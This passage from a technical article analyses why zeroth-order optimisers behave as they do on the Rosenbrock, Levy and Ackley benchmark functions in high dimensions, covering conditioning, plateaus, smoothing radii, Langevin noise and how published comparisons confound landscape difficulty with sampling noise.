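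Whether the optimiser can solve the same quadratic therefore depends on the shape of the perturbation. However, this result depends heavily on the step size and the number of directions. At a step size of 0.3, the loss falls only with at least 12 directions for Gaussian perturbations and at least 18 for rank-one perturbations, and the experiment used 16. With two more directions, or a step size below 0.278, the rank-one run would have converged too.

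The penalty for low rank also shrinks in larger matrices, because mn grows faster than m + n. If the 10,000 parameters of the usual benchmark formed a 100 × 100 matrix, rank-one perturbations would raise the noise by 4 per cent. For a matrix of width 4,096, as in an eight-billion-parameter language model, Kaya and Hashemi put the increase at 0.098 per cent.

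## The Rosenbrock function: a curved valley in two dimensions and in ten thousand

Plain descent needs thousands of steps on the Rosenbrock function even with exact gradients, so the landscape itself slows descent here, unlike on the Quadratic. However, the function's reputation comes from its two-parameter version, and descent is slow on the 10,000-parameter version for a different reason.

### The valley in two dimensions

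With two parameters, the Hessian at the minimum, (1, 1), has the rows (802, −400) and (−400, 200). Its trace is 1,002 and its determinant is 400, so its eigenvalues are about 1,001.6 and 0.4. The larger is the curvature straight across the valley, in the direction (−2, 1), and the smaller is the curvature along the floor, in the direction (1, 2). Their ratio, the condition number, is 2,508. People call the function ill-conditioned because one step size has to work in both directions despite this difference in curvature.

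Near the minimum, a step of plain descent multiplies the error in each of these directions by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature. Any step size above 0.002 diverges across the valley. At 0.001996, just below that limit, the factor across the valley is −0.9992, so the optimiser zigzags between the walls, landing at almost the same height each time. This is still the best fixed step size, and it takes about 5,775 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. A step size of 0.001 stops the zigzag almost at once, because the factor across the valley is −0.0016. But the error along the floor shrinks by only 0.04 per cent per step, so the same reduction takes about 11,500 steps.

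The usual starting point, (−1.2, 1), shows the same behaviour on a larger scale. One step with step size 0.001 reduces F from 24.2 to 5.4, because the gradient points mostly down the valley wall. After that, progress depends on the gentle slope of the valley floor. At (0, 0), for example, the gradient is (−2, 0), so a step moves θ₁ by only 0.002.

Momentum helps with both problems. It adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Pushes across the valley alternate in sign and largely cancel, while pushes along the floor accumulate. For a quadratic bowl with condition number κ, the best momentum setting replaces κ with its square root in the convergence rate. Here √2,508 is about 50, so in the long run the error shrinks by about 4 per cent per step instead of 0.08 per cent.

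Newton's method removes the difference in curvature altogether. Tang and colleagues note that its progress is far less sensitive to conditioning in a well-behaved neighbourhood, and that it converges quadratically near the minimum, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. From (−1.2, 1), full Newton steps give F the values 4.73, 1,412, 0.056, 0.31 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹. F jumps to 1,412 because a Newton step follows a straight line and the valley bends. A full step that changes θ₁ by p lands exactly p² below the parabola, and the second step changes θ₁ by 1.94, so it lands about 3.8 below. Practical versions guard against such jumps, and Tang and colleagues do so by shortening steps with a line search and returning to gradient steps when the estimated Hessian is unreliable.

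Learning curvature from function values takes many queries, though. The design that Tang and colleagues use in their proof needs d² + d + 1 queries to measure the gradient and the full Hessian, or about 100 million in 10,000 dimensions.

### The Hessian in ten thousand dimensions

In the chained function, each parameter appears in at most two terms and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. numbbo's *Visualizations of problem landscapes*, part of the documentation for a widely used benchmark suite, calls the function partially separable, with a "tri-band structure". The Hessian is non-zero only on the diagonal and next to it. At the minimum, the diagonal entries are 802 for the first coordinate, 1,002 for each interior coordinate and 200 for the last, and the neighbouring entries are all −400.

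Away from the ends, a wave that runs along the chain with phase φ from one coordinate to the next has curvature 1,002 − 800 cos φ. This lies between 202 and 1,802, and nearly all the eigenvalues are spread over that range. The exception comes from the end of the chain. For a small displacement v from the minimum,

F ≈ Σ (100(vᵢ₊₁ − 2vᵢ)² + vᵢ²), summed over i = 1, …, d − 1

The steep part is zero when each entry of v is twice the one before it, as in (…, ¼, ½, 1). The remaining part then adds up to 1/3 and the squared length of v is 4/3, so the curvature in this direction is 2 × (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. In the exact solution of the eigenvalue equation for a long chain, the ratio between neighbours is 400/802 instead of 1/2, and the eigenvalue is also 400/802, or about 0.4988. The last coordinate accounts for 75 per cent of the squared length of this direction, and the last three account for more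 than 98 per cent.

A hand calculation confirms that there is only one such direction. Subtracting 202 from every diagonal entry and eliminating the coordinates in order gives pivots of 600, 533, 500, 480 and so on, all above 400 except the last, which is about −402. The number of negative pivots equals the number of eigenvalues below 202, so there is exactly one. No eigenvalue can exceed 1,802, because the absolute values of the entries in each row add up to at most that. The smallest eigenvalue approaches the limit quickly as the chain lengthens, from 0.399 in two dimensions to 0.475 in three and 0.493 in four.

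Some authors extend the function differently, by adding up d/2 separate two-parameter copies with no links between them. The two extensions have similar condition numbers but very different shapes:

| At the minimum | Two parameters | 5,000 separate pairs | Chain of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,802 |
| Condition number | 2,508 | 2,508 | 3,613 |
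| Directions with curvature below 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1.0 | 5,002 | 5,560 |

Without its one soft direction, the chain would have a condition number of 8.9. Close to the minimum, plain descent with exact gradients and a step size of 0.001 therefore reduces the loss in all the other directions a millionfold in about 31 steps. The soft direction hardly moves in that time, but it accounts for only one part in 20 million of the initial loss if the starting errors are random and equally large in every coordinate. A plot of the optimality gap would have to span more than seven orders of magnitude to show the ill-conditioning. With separate pairs, the ill-conditioning would show once the gap had fallen by a factor of about 2,500.

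So the condition number is a poor measure of how hard the chained function is to optimise. It is higher than in two dimensions, yet the region around the minimum is much easier for plain descent, and the difficulty is in reaching that region.

### Starting near the origin

At the origin, F is d − 1, or 9,999, because every term equals 1. The term (1 − θᵢ)² pulls each interior coordinate towards 1 with a force of about 2, while the link to its predecessor pulls it towards θᵢ₋₁², which is almost zero, with a curvature of 200. The two pulls balance near θᵢ = 2/200 = 0.01.

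More exactly, if neighbouring coordinates all have the value c, the gradient in each of them is

(1 − c)(200c − 400c² − 2)

This is zero at c = 0.0102, at c = 0.4898 and at c = 1. Descent from the origin brings nearly every coordinate to the lowest of these values, where each term is 0.99 and F is about 0.99(d − 1) = 9,898. Moving all the coordinates up together from there does not work, because each term rises to 6.5 at c = 0.49 before it falls.

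The way out begins at θ₁, because no earlier coordinate constrains it. On the valley floor each coordinate is the square of the one before it, so as θ₁ rises towards 1, the target for θ₂ rises, and as θ₂ follows, so does the target for θ₃. When θ₁ has reached 0.99, θ₅ is about 0.85 and θ₈ about 0.28, but θ₁₀ would be only 0.006 (or about 0.01, once its own pull towards 1 is included). The solution therefore spreads down the chain as a front, with coordinates near 1 behind it and near 0.01 ahead of it. F falls by about 0.99 for each coordinate the front passes.

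Advancing the front by one coordinate along the valley floor lowers F by about 1. The squared speed of the coordinates, measured per unit of front position, is close to (ln 2)/4 = 0.173. Plain descent therefore needs about 0.173/η steps per coordinate. The curvature of 1,802 behind the front keeps η below 0.0011. At η = 0.001, the front passes one coordinate in roughly 170 steps and takes about 1.7 million steps to cross the whole chain. The landscape alone would leave F near 9,780 after 20,000 steps with exact gradients.

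Momentum speeds up the front by allowing larger effective steps, but the front still has to pass the coordinates in order. Curvature information doesn't remove this dependence. At the origin the Hessian is diagonal, with entries of 2 for θ₁ and 202 for each interior coordinate, so a full Newton step moves θ₁ to 1 but the interior coordinates only to 0.0099. The length of the chain matters more here than the number of parameters. When Tang and colleagues tested a 1,000-dimensional Rosenbrock function, only 30 of the variables were active, so a front would have had at most 30 coordinates to cross.

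Sampling few directions slows the front much further. Around the plateau the curvature is close to 200 in nearly every direction, and the sampling noise derived for the Quadratic limits the useful step size to about K divided by the sum of the curvatures, or 0.000005 for K = 10. At that step size the front would need about 34,000 steps per coordinate, and even θ₁ would have reached only about 0.2 after 20,000 steps.

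### What an early fall in the loss means

The first part of a run from the origin is much like a run on the Quadratic. Apart from θ₁, the surface there is an almost perfectly round bowl with curvature 200, and a single exact gradient step of size 0.005 takes F from 9,999 to about 9,898. A zeroth-order optimiser takes thousands of steps to make the same descent because it samples few directions. An optimiser that reaches the plateau sooner than another has estimated gradients better or used a better step size on a round bowl, before either has had to follow the valley.

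From other starting points, the early fall can be far larger and just as uninformative. Simon Fraser University's *Rosenbrock Function*, a page in an online function library, gives the usual search region as −5 to 10 in each coordinate, or sometimes −2.048 to 2.048. In 10,000 dimensions, the function's expected value at a random point in the smaller region is about 4.9 million. The plateau at 9,898 is 99.8 per cent lower, although nearly all the coordinates there are still about 0.99 from their values at the minimiser.

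The same page says that the valley is easy to find but that converging to the minimum is difficult. That is a fair description, but in the chained version, finding the valley can account for almost all of the visible drop in a plot.

Some starting points avoid the plateau. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*, start every coordinate near 3 in 500 dimensions. Because 3 is well above the dividing value of 0.49, the coordinates can descend to 1 together without waiting for a front. Starting there therefore tests something different from starting at the origin, even though the formula is the same.

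Jang and colleagues report the distance to the minimiser as well as the function value. They divide F by the number of terms, so the plateau would score 0.99 on their scale. Their best method reached a point where the value was still 3.11, but its mean squared distance from the minimiser was only 0.02 per coordinate, compared with 0.98 for the plateau. Near the minimiser, small errors across the steep links raise the value more than leaving every coordinate at 0.01 does, so ranking by value alone would put the plateau ahead.

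### The second minimum

A function is unimodal if it has only one local minimum. The two-parameter Rosenbrock function is unimodal, and many authors assume that versions with more parameters are too. Simon Fraser University's page describes the function as unimodal in any number of dimensions, and *Sampling-Based Zero-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) still describes the chained form that way.

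The label "unimodal" is wrong for the Rosenbrock function in four or more dimensions. Shang and Qiu (2006) report in *A Note on the Extended Rosenbrock Function* that it has two minima in every dimension from 4 to 30. They credit Hansen and Deb with noticing in 2001 and 2002 that the function was not unimodal, though without a theoretical analysis.

The extra minimum exists because squaring hides a sign. If θ₁ is −1 and every other coordinate is 1, all the links are satisfied and F is only 4, from the single term (1 − θ₁)². Whether an optimiser can slide away from there depends on the length of the chain. On the valley floor, with θ₁ = s, θ₂ = s², θ₃ = s⁴ and so on,

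F = (1 − s)² + (1 − s²)² + (1 − s⁴)² + …, with d − 1 terms

With three parameters the slope of this expression is −2(1 − s)(2s² + 2s + 1), which is negative for every s below 1, so the floor runs downhill all the way from s = −1 to the minimum. The fourth parameter adds the term (1 − s⁴)², which is zero at s = −1 and rises as s moves towards 0. This creates a dip near s = −0.79. The corresponding local minimum of the four-dimensional function lies slightly off the floor, at about (−0.78, 0.61, 0.38, 0.15), where F is 3.70.

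In longer chains this minimum moves closer to (−1, 1, …, 1). In 10,000 dimensions, a calculation from the Hessian at that point puts the minimum at θ₁ ≈ −0.993 and θ₂ ≈ 0.997, with the other coordinates even closer to 1 and F about 3.99. A run that levels off near 4 has probably found this minimum. The first coordinate has the wrong sign but the other 9,999 are nearly correct, so the error is visible only on a logarithmic plot.

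Kok and Sandrock (2009), in *Locating and characterizing the stationary points of the extended rosenbrock function*, looked for all the points where the gradient vanishes in two extensions of the function. They proved that one extension has a single stationary point, the global minimum. For the other, they ran Newton's method from many starting points and found only two local minimisers in dimensions up to 100. This search does not rule out a third, but one is unlikely because only θ₁ can settle near −1. The links pull every later coordinate towards the square of the one before it, which cannot be negative.

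Kok and Sandrock found many saddle points, where the gradient is zero but F still falls in some directions. In high dimensions, two of these have only one downhill direction, so they can look almost like local minima. Their simulations suggest that uniform random search is unlikely to escape the saddle points. A standard particle swarm, which moves a population of candidate solutions, also had difficulty when one of its initial members was at a saddle.

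None of these points blocks the path from the origin. Descent in small enough steps from there keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1, because the gradient at the edges of that region never pushes a coordinate out. Within the region, the all-ones point is the only place where the gradient vanishes. To see this, write rᵢ for θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ², the mismatch in link i. Setting the gradient in the last coordinate to zero gives r₍d−1₎ = 0, and for the interior coordinates it gives

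rᵢ₋₁ = 2θᵢrᵢ + (1 − θᵢ)/100

Working backwards along the chain shows that r₁ is positive if any interior coordinate is below 1. The gradient in θ₁, −400θ₁r₁ − 2(1 − θ₁), is then strictly negative. Plain descent with exact gradients therefore reaches the global minimum from the origin if it runs long enough. A flat curve near 9,898 means the front is moving slowly, not that the optimiser is trapped in a local minimum.

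## The Levy and Ackley functions: local minima and what smoothing does to them

Plain gradient descent with exact gradients, started from the origin, eventually reaches the minimum of the Rosenbrock function. On the Levy and Ackley functions, it often stops at a local minimum instead. A zeroth-order optimiser at a fixed radius follows the smoothed objective F_μ, but smoothing mostly doesn't remove these local minima at the radii that recent comparisons use.

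### One coordinate of the Levy function

The Levy function is separable, so its behaviour in 10,000 dimensions can be read off single coordinates. The first and last have terms of their own. Each of the other 9,998 contributes

g(θ) = v² (6 − 5 cos(2πv + 2)), with v = (θ − 1)/4

This is the middle term of the definition with the squared sine rewritten as a cosine. The factor v² is a bowl centred on θ = 1, and the bracket multiplies it by something between 1 and 11, repeating every four units of θ. The turning points nearest the minimum, and the value at the origin, are:

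| θ | g(θ) | |
|---|---|---|
| −0.093 | 0.0895 | local minimum |
| 0 | 0.0908 | slopes up to the right |
| 0.148 | 0.0932 | top of a barrier |
| 1 | 0 | global minimum |
| 2.66 | 1.12 | top of a barrier |
| 3.66 | 0.454 | local minimum |

Close to θ = 1 the bracket is about 8.08, which gives a curvature of 1.01. Within 0.1 of the minimum, g differs from a parabola by less than 10 per cent. The first coordinate has a curvature of 2.24 and the last 0.125, so the condition number is 18, but the other 9,998 coordinates all have a curvature of 1.01. In this region the optimiser is again on a round bowl, and sampling ten directions per step limits it in the same way as on the Quadratic.

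At the origin, where descent starts, F is about 909. Each interior coordinate has a slope of +0.023 there, so descent decreases it, moving it away from the global minimum. Plain descent with exact gradients and small steps takes the first and last coordinates to 1 and leaves the other 9,998 at −0.093. The loss levels off at 895, only 1.5 per cent below its starting value. Because the gradients are exact, this plateau is due to the landscape.

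The barrier that causes this is only 0.0037 high. If every coordinate had started at 0.2 instead of 0, or anywhere else between 0.148 and 2.66, small steps would have taken them all to the minimum. If the coordinates start at random between −10 and 10, the usual search region, about one in eight lands in that interval. The final loss then depends mostly on where the other seven-eighths started.

### The funnel and the ripples of the Ackley function

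Two averages determine the value of the Ackley function. One is the root-mean-square coordinate, r = ‖θ‖/√d, and the other is the average cosine, c = Σcos(2πθᵢ)/d. In these terms,

F = 20(1 − exp(−0.2r)) + e − exp(c)

The funnel, which depends on r, contributes between 0 and 20, and the ripples, which depend on c, add between 0 and 2.35. The function therefore never exceeds 22.35 in any dimension.

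The gradient has two corresponding parts. The funnel part points away from the origin and has length 4 exp(−0.2r)/√d. The ripple part has component (2π/d) exp(c) sin(2πθᵢ) along coordinate i. The length of the ripple part is zero when all coordinates are whole numbers, about 4.4/√d at a random point, and at most 9.2/√d. Both parts shrink as 1/√d because each depends on an average over d coordinates. Changing one coordinate changes that average by about 1/d, so the gradient has d components of size about 1/d, which have a combined length of about 1/√d.

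At a random point in the usual search region, r is about 18.9 and the ripples' gradient is roughly fifty times as large as the funnel's. Gradient descent with exact gradients and small steps then moves each coordinate into a nearby dimple, close to a whole number. F falls from about 21.3 to 19.5 and stays there.

Near Ackley's global minimum, F ≈ 4r + 53r². The linear term comes from the tip of the funnel and is the larger of the two when r is below about 0.075. Near the tip, the gradient's length stays close to 4/√d however small r becomes, so a fixed step size eventually overshoots. In 10,000 dimensions, with exact gradients and a step size of 10, gradient descent ends up jumping between two opposite points at r ≈ 0.002, where F is about 0.009. On the Quadratic, the gradient shrinks with the distance to the minimum, so a fixed step size can converge to it.

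### Sums, averages and a shared learning rate

The quadratic, Levy and Rosenbrock functions are sums over coordinates. At a fixed distance per coordinate from the minimiser, their values grow roughly in proportion to the dimension d, and their gradient norms in proportion to √d. Ackley's value stays the same as d grows, and its gradient norm shrinks. The table gives the figures for 10,000 dimensions, with every coordinate one unit from its value at the minimum. The last column gives the largest step size at which gradient descent with exact gradients stays near the minimum once it is there.

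| Function | Point | F | Gradient length | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | (1, …, 1) | 5,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Rosenbrock | (0, …, 0) | 9,999 | 200 | 0.0011 |
| Levy | (0, …, 0) | 909 | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| Ackley | (1, …, 1) | 3.63 | 0.033 | about 190 |

No single learning rate suits plain descent on all four functions. At 0.001, which is about right for Rosenbrock, descent on the Ackley funnel lowers r by at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or less than 0.01 over 20,000 steps, so the curve would look flat even with exact gradients and no ripples. At a rate of 10, descent would diverge on the other three.

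Jang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each function separately in 500 dimensions. For ZO-SGD, which is plain descent on estimated gradients, they chose 10 on Ackley and 0.01 on Rosenbrock. Both were the largest values they tried, so the best settings may be higher still. They also divided the Rosenbrock function by its number of terms, and without that division the equivalent learning rate would be about 0.00002.

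Adaptive update rules avoid most of this problem. Qiu and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.001 on all four functions, but with two relatives of Adam. Multiplying F by a constant scales both the running average of the gradients and the square root it is divided by, so the constant cancels, except for the effect of a small term that prevents division by zero. The learning rate then roughly limits how far each coordinate moves per step.

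Most of that movement is sampling noise when K = 10. With ordinary Adam and all coordinates equally far from the minimum, each step advances a coordinate by about √(K/d) times the learning rate, or 3 per cent of it. That adds up to about 0.6 in 20,000 steps on both Ackley and the Quadratic.

### What smoothing removes

Smoothing flattens a wave by an amount that depends on its period. Averaging a cosine of period p over Gaussian perturbations of radius μ multiplies it by exp(−2π²μ²/p²). Ackley's ripples have period 1 and Levy's have period 4:

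| Radius μ | Ackley cosine keeps | Levy cosine keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.821 | 0.988 |
| 0.2 | 0.454 | 0.952 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.735 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Ackley's average cosine sits inside an exponential, and averaging an exponential is not in general the same as taking the exponential of an average. In 10,000 dimensions the difference is negligible. A single perturbed point already contains 10,000 independent perturbations, so its average cosine is typically within 0.01 of the expected value. To a good approximation,

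F_μ = 20(1 − exp(−0.2√(r² + μ²))) + e − exp(c · exp(−2π²μ²))

The radius also rounds off the tip of the funnel, but the minimum stays at the origin.

Along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the barriers between local minima disappear once the funnel's slope exceeds the steepest opposing slope of the smoothed ripples. This takes a smoothing radius of about 0.2 if descent starts with coordinates near 1, 0.27 near 5 and 0.47 near 20, where the funnel is flatter. Qiu and colleagues use μ = 0.05, which leaves all of these barriers in place.

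The Levy function's local minimum beside the origin is easier to remove than you would expect from the table, because its barrier is so low. Smoothing with a Gaussian of radius about 0.12 removes it, even though the cosine keeps 98 per cent of its height. At a radius of 0.05 the minimum remains, but its steepest uphill slope falls from 0.023 to 0.019. Removing the deeper minimum near 3.66 takes a radius of about 0.6.

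All these radii are for Gaussian directions. With unit-sphere directions, the same μ moves each coordinate only 1/√d as far. In 10,000 dimensions, μ = 0.05 moves each coordinate by 0.0005, and smoothing leaves Ackley's cosine term at 99.9995 per cent of its height. Matching a Gaussian radius of 0.5 requires a unit-sphere radius of 50.

Smoothing therefore cannot explain the differences between optimisers in a comparison such as that of Qiu and colleagues, who give every method the same radius. Their optimiser, ZoAR, reuses values from the last six steps, which they suggest is equivalent to using a smaller μ. But by one of their theorems, the estimate averages to the mean of the smoothed gradients at those recent positions, all at the original μ. The positions are only about 0.001 per step apart in each coordinate, so averaging over them leaves ripples one unit wide almost unchanged.

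The radius does affect the offset in one-sided differences. At (1, …, 1) in 10,000 dimensions, a Gaussian perturbation with μ = 0.05 raises Ackley's value by 0.13 on average, mostly because it moves the coordinates away from the bottoms of their dimples. Dividing by μ gives an offset of 2.6 in every measured slope, about 80 times the typical signal of 0.033. On the Quadratic at the same point, the offset is 2.5 times the signal. Subtracting the average of the perturbed values removes the offset and leaves random variation about as large as the signal.

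ZoAR does subtract such an average. If Qiu and colleagues used Gaussian directions in these experiments, this may be why they report a sixteenfold speed-up over the ordinary estimator on Ackley but an eightfold speed-up on the Quadratic and Rosenbrock functions. The gain would then come from less noise rather than a smoother landscape.

### Starting with a wide radius

Some methods deliberately start with a smoothing radius wide enough to remove the ripples, then shrink it during the run. The optimiser first follows the funnel and later responds to the detail around the minimum. Jang and colleagues tested several of these methods against their own, ProMoT, which keeps the radius fixed. ProMoT applies an increasing transformation to the objective before smoothing, which gives the best sampled points more weight. It also draws perturbations from a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails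 than a Gaussian. A variant, ProMoT-loo, subtracts a leave-one-out baseline.

They ran each method on Ackley in 500 dimensions for 400 steps, with 50 samples per step, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Every coordinate started near 5, so the mean squared distance from the minimiser per coordinate started at about 25. For some of the methods, the table shows the smallest value of this distance that each reached.

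| Method | Initial radius | Change in radius | Initial learning rate | Distance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSGF | 0.1 | shrinks by factor 0.9 | 0.1 | 24.90 |
| ZO-SLGHr | 0.5 | shrinks by factor 0.99 | 5 | 0.57 |
| ZO-SGD | 0.1 | none | 10 | 0.28 |
| ProMoT | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| ProMoT-loo | 0.1 | none | 0.5 | 0.04 |

ZO-SLGHd reached 0.58. It has the same initial radius and shrinking factor as ZO-SLGHr, plus a separate step size for updating the radius. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its sampling distribution, reached 0.09.

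RSGF and ZO-SGD start with the same radius, at which Ackley's cosine keeps 82 per cent of its height, yet one hardly moved and the other nearly reached the minimum. The difference is more likely to come from the learning rate, since a shrinking radius does not account for it.

The starting point is almost at the bottom of a dimple. At the dimple's minimum, every coordinate is 4.986, so the mean squared distance is 24.86. RSGF scored 24.90, as an optimiser would if it never left the dimple. The curvature there is 0.21 without smoothing and 0.15 at a radius of 0.1. By the step-size limit derived for the Quadratic, an optimiser using 50 directions in 500 dimensions can settle in the dimple only if its learning rate is below about 1. Jang and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 for RSGF, and 1, 5 and 10 for ZO-SGD and the two ZO-SLGH methods. At the chosen values of 5 and 10, the sampling noise that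 slows progress on the Quadratic helps here, because it throws the optimiser out of the dimple whatever the radius.

The two ZO-SLGH methods started with a smoothing radius of 0.5, which is wide enough to reduce the cosine term to less than 1 per cent of its amplitude. But their learning rate was also too large for them to settle in a local minimum, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the smoothing or the learning rate got them past the local minima. ZO-SGD got closer to the global minimum with a fixed radius that leaves most of the ripples in place.

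Jang and colleagues attribute ProMoT's advantage partly to its heavier tails, which they say keep more samples in distant regions. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the tails, because a logistic distribution with scale 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.18, so its perturbations are typically 1.8 times as long as Gaussian ones with the same nominal radius. At equal standard deviation, the heavier tails smooth the Ackley function slightly less. The logistic distribution leaves 56 per cent of the cosine term's amplitude, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.18 would leave 52 per cent.

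The transformation probably contributes little to ProMoT-loo's result either. In 500 dimensions, the values at its sampled points differ by only a few hundredths, and at the chosen setting these differences change the points' relative weights by a few per cent. The baseline is a more likely cause, although the two ProMoT variants also differ in radius.

Zhang narrows the search by rescaling the region instead of the perturbation. The algorithm samples points from a probability density proportional to exp(−λF), where a large λ concentrates the density on low values of F. It then moves the centre of the search towards the sampled points, adjusts each coordinate's scale separately, and samples again. Zhang shows why one round of sampling is not enough. When N points are drawn from a fixed smooth density, the bound on the gap between the density's peak and its highest sampled value shrinks only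 as N^(−2/d), so halving the bound in 100 dimensions takes 2⁵⁰ times as many points. Zhang reports consistent performance in more than 100 dimensions on a set of functions that includes Ackley and Levy.

### Adding noise

Another way out of a local minimum is to add random noise to every step. In the Langevin algorithm, the update is

θ ← θ − ηĝ + √(2ηT) z

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and T is a temperature that sets the strength of the noise. If F rises fast enough at large distances, the positions settle into a distribution close to one proportional to exp(−F/T), which concentrates around the global minimum as T falls. But lower temperatures also make barriers harder to cross.

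In *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the expected optimality gap when ĝ is computed from function values alone. The temperature T must be roughly proportional to the target gap divided by d. The number of function evaluations grows with the cube of a constant that measures how slowly the noise mixes between valleys, and this constant can grow exponentially with both d and 1/T. The bounds therefore guarantee that the method eventually works, but not that it needs a practical number of evaluations in 10,000 dimensions.

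Naldi and colleagues tested the method with unit-sphere directions on Ackley, Levy and Rastrigin in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, with a fixed budget of evaluations. Too much noise made the runs diverge or scattered them widely around the minimum. Too little noise could also hurt, because the runs then needed more steps than the budget allowed. Using more directions per step allowed larger steps and generally helped, until the budget left too few steps to escape local minima. This last effect was clearest on Rastrigin.

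The theory does not cover these experiments. The proofs assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that, far from the origin, gradient steps pull the iterate back toward it with a strength proportional to distance. Ackley violates both conditions. Its values are also bounded, so exp(−F/T) has an infinite integral over the whole space and there is no distribution for the algorithm to converge to.

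The funnel can still hold the optimiser for a long time if the noise is weak enough. If we ignore the ripples, noise pushes r outwards with strength dT/r, and the funnel pulls it back with strength 4 exp(−0.2r). The two can balance only if dT is below 7.4, the maximum of 4r exp(−0.2r). In 10,000 dimensions, the temperature T must therefore be below 0.00074.

Levy can be optimised with more noise than Ackley. Its interior coordinates are independent, so each crosses its own barrier, and the barrier beside the origin is 0.0037 high whatever the number of dimensions. At a temperature of 0.0037, the standard estimate for escape over a barrier gives about 450 steps per coordinate with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. The noise would keep the loss near 19, far below the 895 at which noiseless descent stops, and lowering the temperature later would reduce it further. With K = 10, however,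 sampling error limits the step size to about 0.001, and escape takes about 45,000 steps per coordinate. On Ackley that temperature is five times too high and the optimiser would drift away from the minimum, so a shared noise level fails for the same reason as a shared learning rate.

An optimiser can also add noise by accident. Near Levy's trap, one-sided differences with Gaussian directions and μ = 0.05 have an offset of about 110. With K = 10 and a step size of 0.001, plain descent moves each coordinate at random by about 0.034 per step. The barrier is 0.24 away, so a coordinate can cross it in about fifty steps. The same noise also moves coordinates out of the global valley, which raises the loss. Two-sided differences are more accurate, but their noise shrinks with the gradient, so the optimiser stays in the trap.

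## How to separate the two effects, and how far published comparisons do so

A single loss curve rarely shows what is limiting an optimiser, because sampling noise slows progress on the Quadratic but can help the optimiser escape a local minimum on Levy. Rerunning the same optimiser with more accurate gradients reveals the limiting factor.

### One update rule, three kinds of gradient

Fix a function, a starting point and an update rule. Then run the optimiser with each of these:

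- the exact gradient of F;
- the gradient of the smoothed objective F_μ;
- the ordinary estimate from K directions, for several values of K, such as 10, 100 and 1,000.

The measure for each run is the number of steps it needs to reach the same optimality gap. In the exact runs, differences between functions come from the landscape. On a single function, the smoothed run's step count divided by the exact run's gives the slowdown from smoothing, and a sampled run's step count divided by the smoothed run's gives the slowdown from having only K directions. As K grows, the sampled runs should approach the smoothed run.

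A run that never reaches the target has no step count, but the value at which it levels off is still informative. Exact descent from the origin on Levy levels off at 895, and no number of directions at a small radius would reach a lower value.

With one-sided differences, the gap between the smoothed and sampled runs reflects both the offset noise and the shortage of directions. The exact-slope baseline of Liu and colleagues separates these effects by keeping the K directions but using the true slope along each.

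The exact gradient is easy to derive for all four functions. In 10,000 dimensions, estimating the smoothed gradient from function values would take millions of directions per step, but the experimenter can instead average exact gradients at randomly perturbed points. This works because F_μ is an average of shifted copies of F, so its gradient is the average of ∇F(θ + μu). On the Quadratic at (1, …, 1), with Gaussian directions and μ = 0.05, the exact gradient at a single perturbed point is within 5 per cent of the smoothed gradient. The estimate from function values would need four million directions to be as accurate.

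For the Rosenbrock function, Gaussian smoothing has an exact formula:

F_μ(θ) = Σ (100(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ² − μ²)² + (1 − θᵢ)² + 400μ²θᵢ²) + constant, summed over i = 1, …, d − 1

The new term 400μ²θᵢ² appears because a small change in θᵢ shifts the valley floor by 2θᵢ times as much, so perturbations raise the objective more at larger θᵢ. This term pulls coordinates towards 0, while (1 − θᵢ)² pulls them towards 1. At μ = 0.05 it equals θᵢ², so a coordinate near 0 adds as much to the smoothed objective as one near 1. The front that carries the solution down the chain then stalls after the first few coordinates, even with unlimited directions. At μ = 0.1 the term is 4θᵢ², and the front moves backwards because the smoothed objective is lower on the plateau than near (1, …, 1).

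Smoothing can therefore change which point the optimiser moves towards, and two of the comparisons below use these radii. Sampling directions from the unit sphere with the same μ avoids the problem because it makes the extra term 10,000 times smaller.

### Why the costs do not add up

How much sampling few directions slows descent depends on the landscape. The table compares two quadratics in 10,000 dimensions, one perfectly round and the other with a single steep direction. It shows how many steps plain descent needs to halve the loss at the best fixed step size, once the steep direction has settled.

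| Curvatures | Exact gradient | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 694 |
| One equal to 1, the rest 0.0001 | 1,733 | 2,660 |

Sampling ten directions (K = 10) slows descent by a factor of hundreds on the round bowl but only by about half on the other function. Noise slows descent most when many directions are strongly curved, and the effective rank is 10,000 for the bowl but only 2 for the other function. With exact gradients, the other function is more than a thousand times as hard as the bowl, but it would appear only about four times as hard in a test that used only K = 10.

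Sampling can also improve the result. Where noise helps coordinates cross a barrier, as it can on Levy, a sampled run may finish at a lower value than the exact one, and using more directions would then make the result worse.

Adam complicates this further because it behaves differently with noisy gradients. With exact gradients, it gives each coordinate its own scale. At K = 10 in 10,000 dimensions, with gradient entries of similar size, about 99.9 per cent of the squared estimate is noise that is equally strong in every coordinate, so dividing by its square root does little more than set the overall step length. Running plain gradient descent alongside Adam shows how much of any slowdown comes from losing the separate scales.

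### A step size for each run

Every run needs its own step size. On the Quadratic, the best step size is 1 with exact gradients and about 0.001 with ten sampled directions. If both runs used 0.001, the exact run would halve the loss in 346 steps and the sampled run in 694. Sampling would then appear to only double the number of steps, although the exact run finishes in one step with a step size of 1.

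The experimenter should search over learning rates separately for each run, and widen the range if the best value falls at its edge. The main benefit of a better gradient is that it permits longer steps. Giving every method the same learning rate, a common way to make a comparison look fair, hides that benefit in this design.

### What the angle with the true gradient adds

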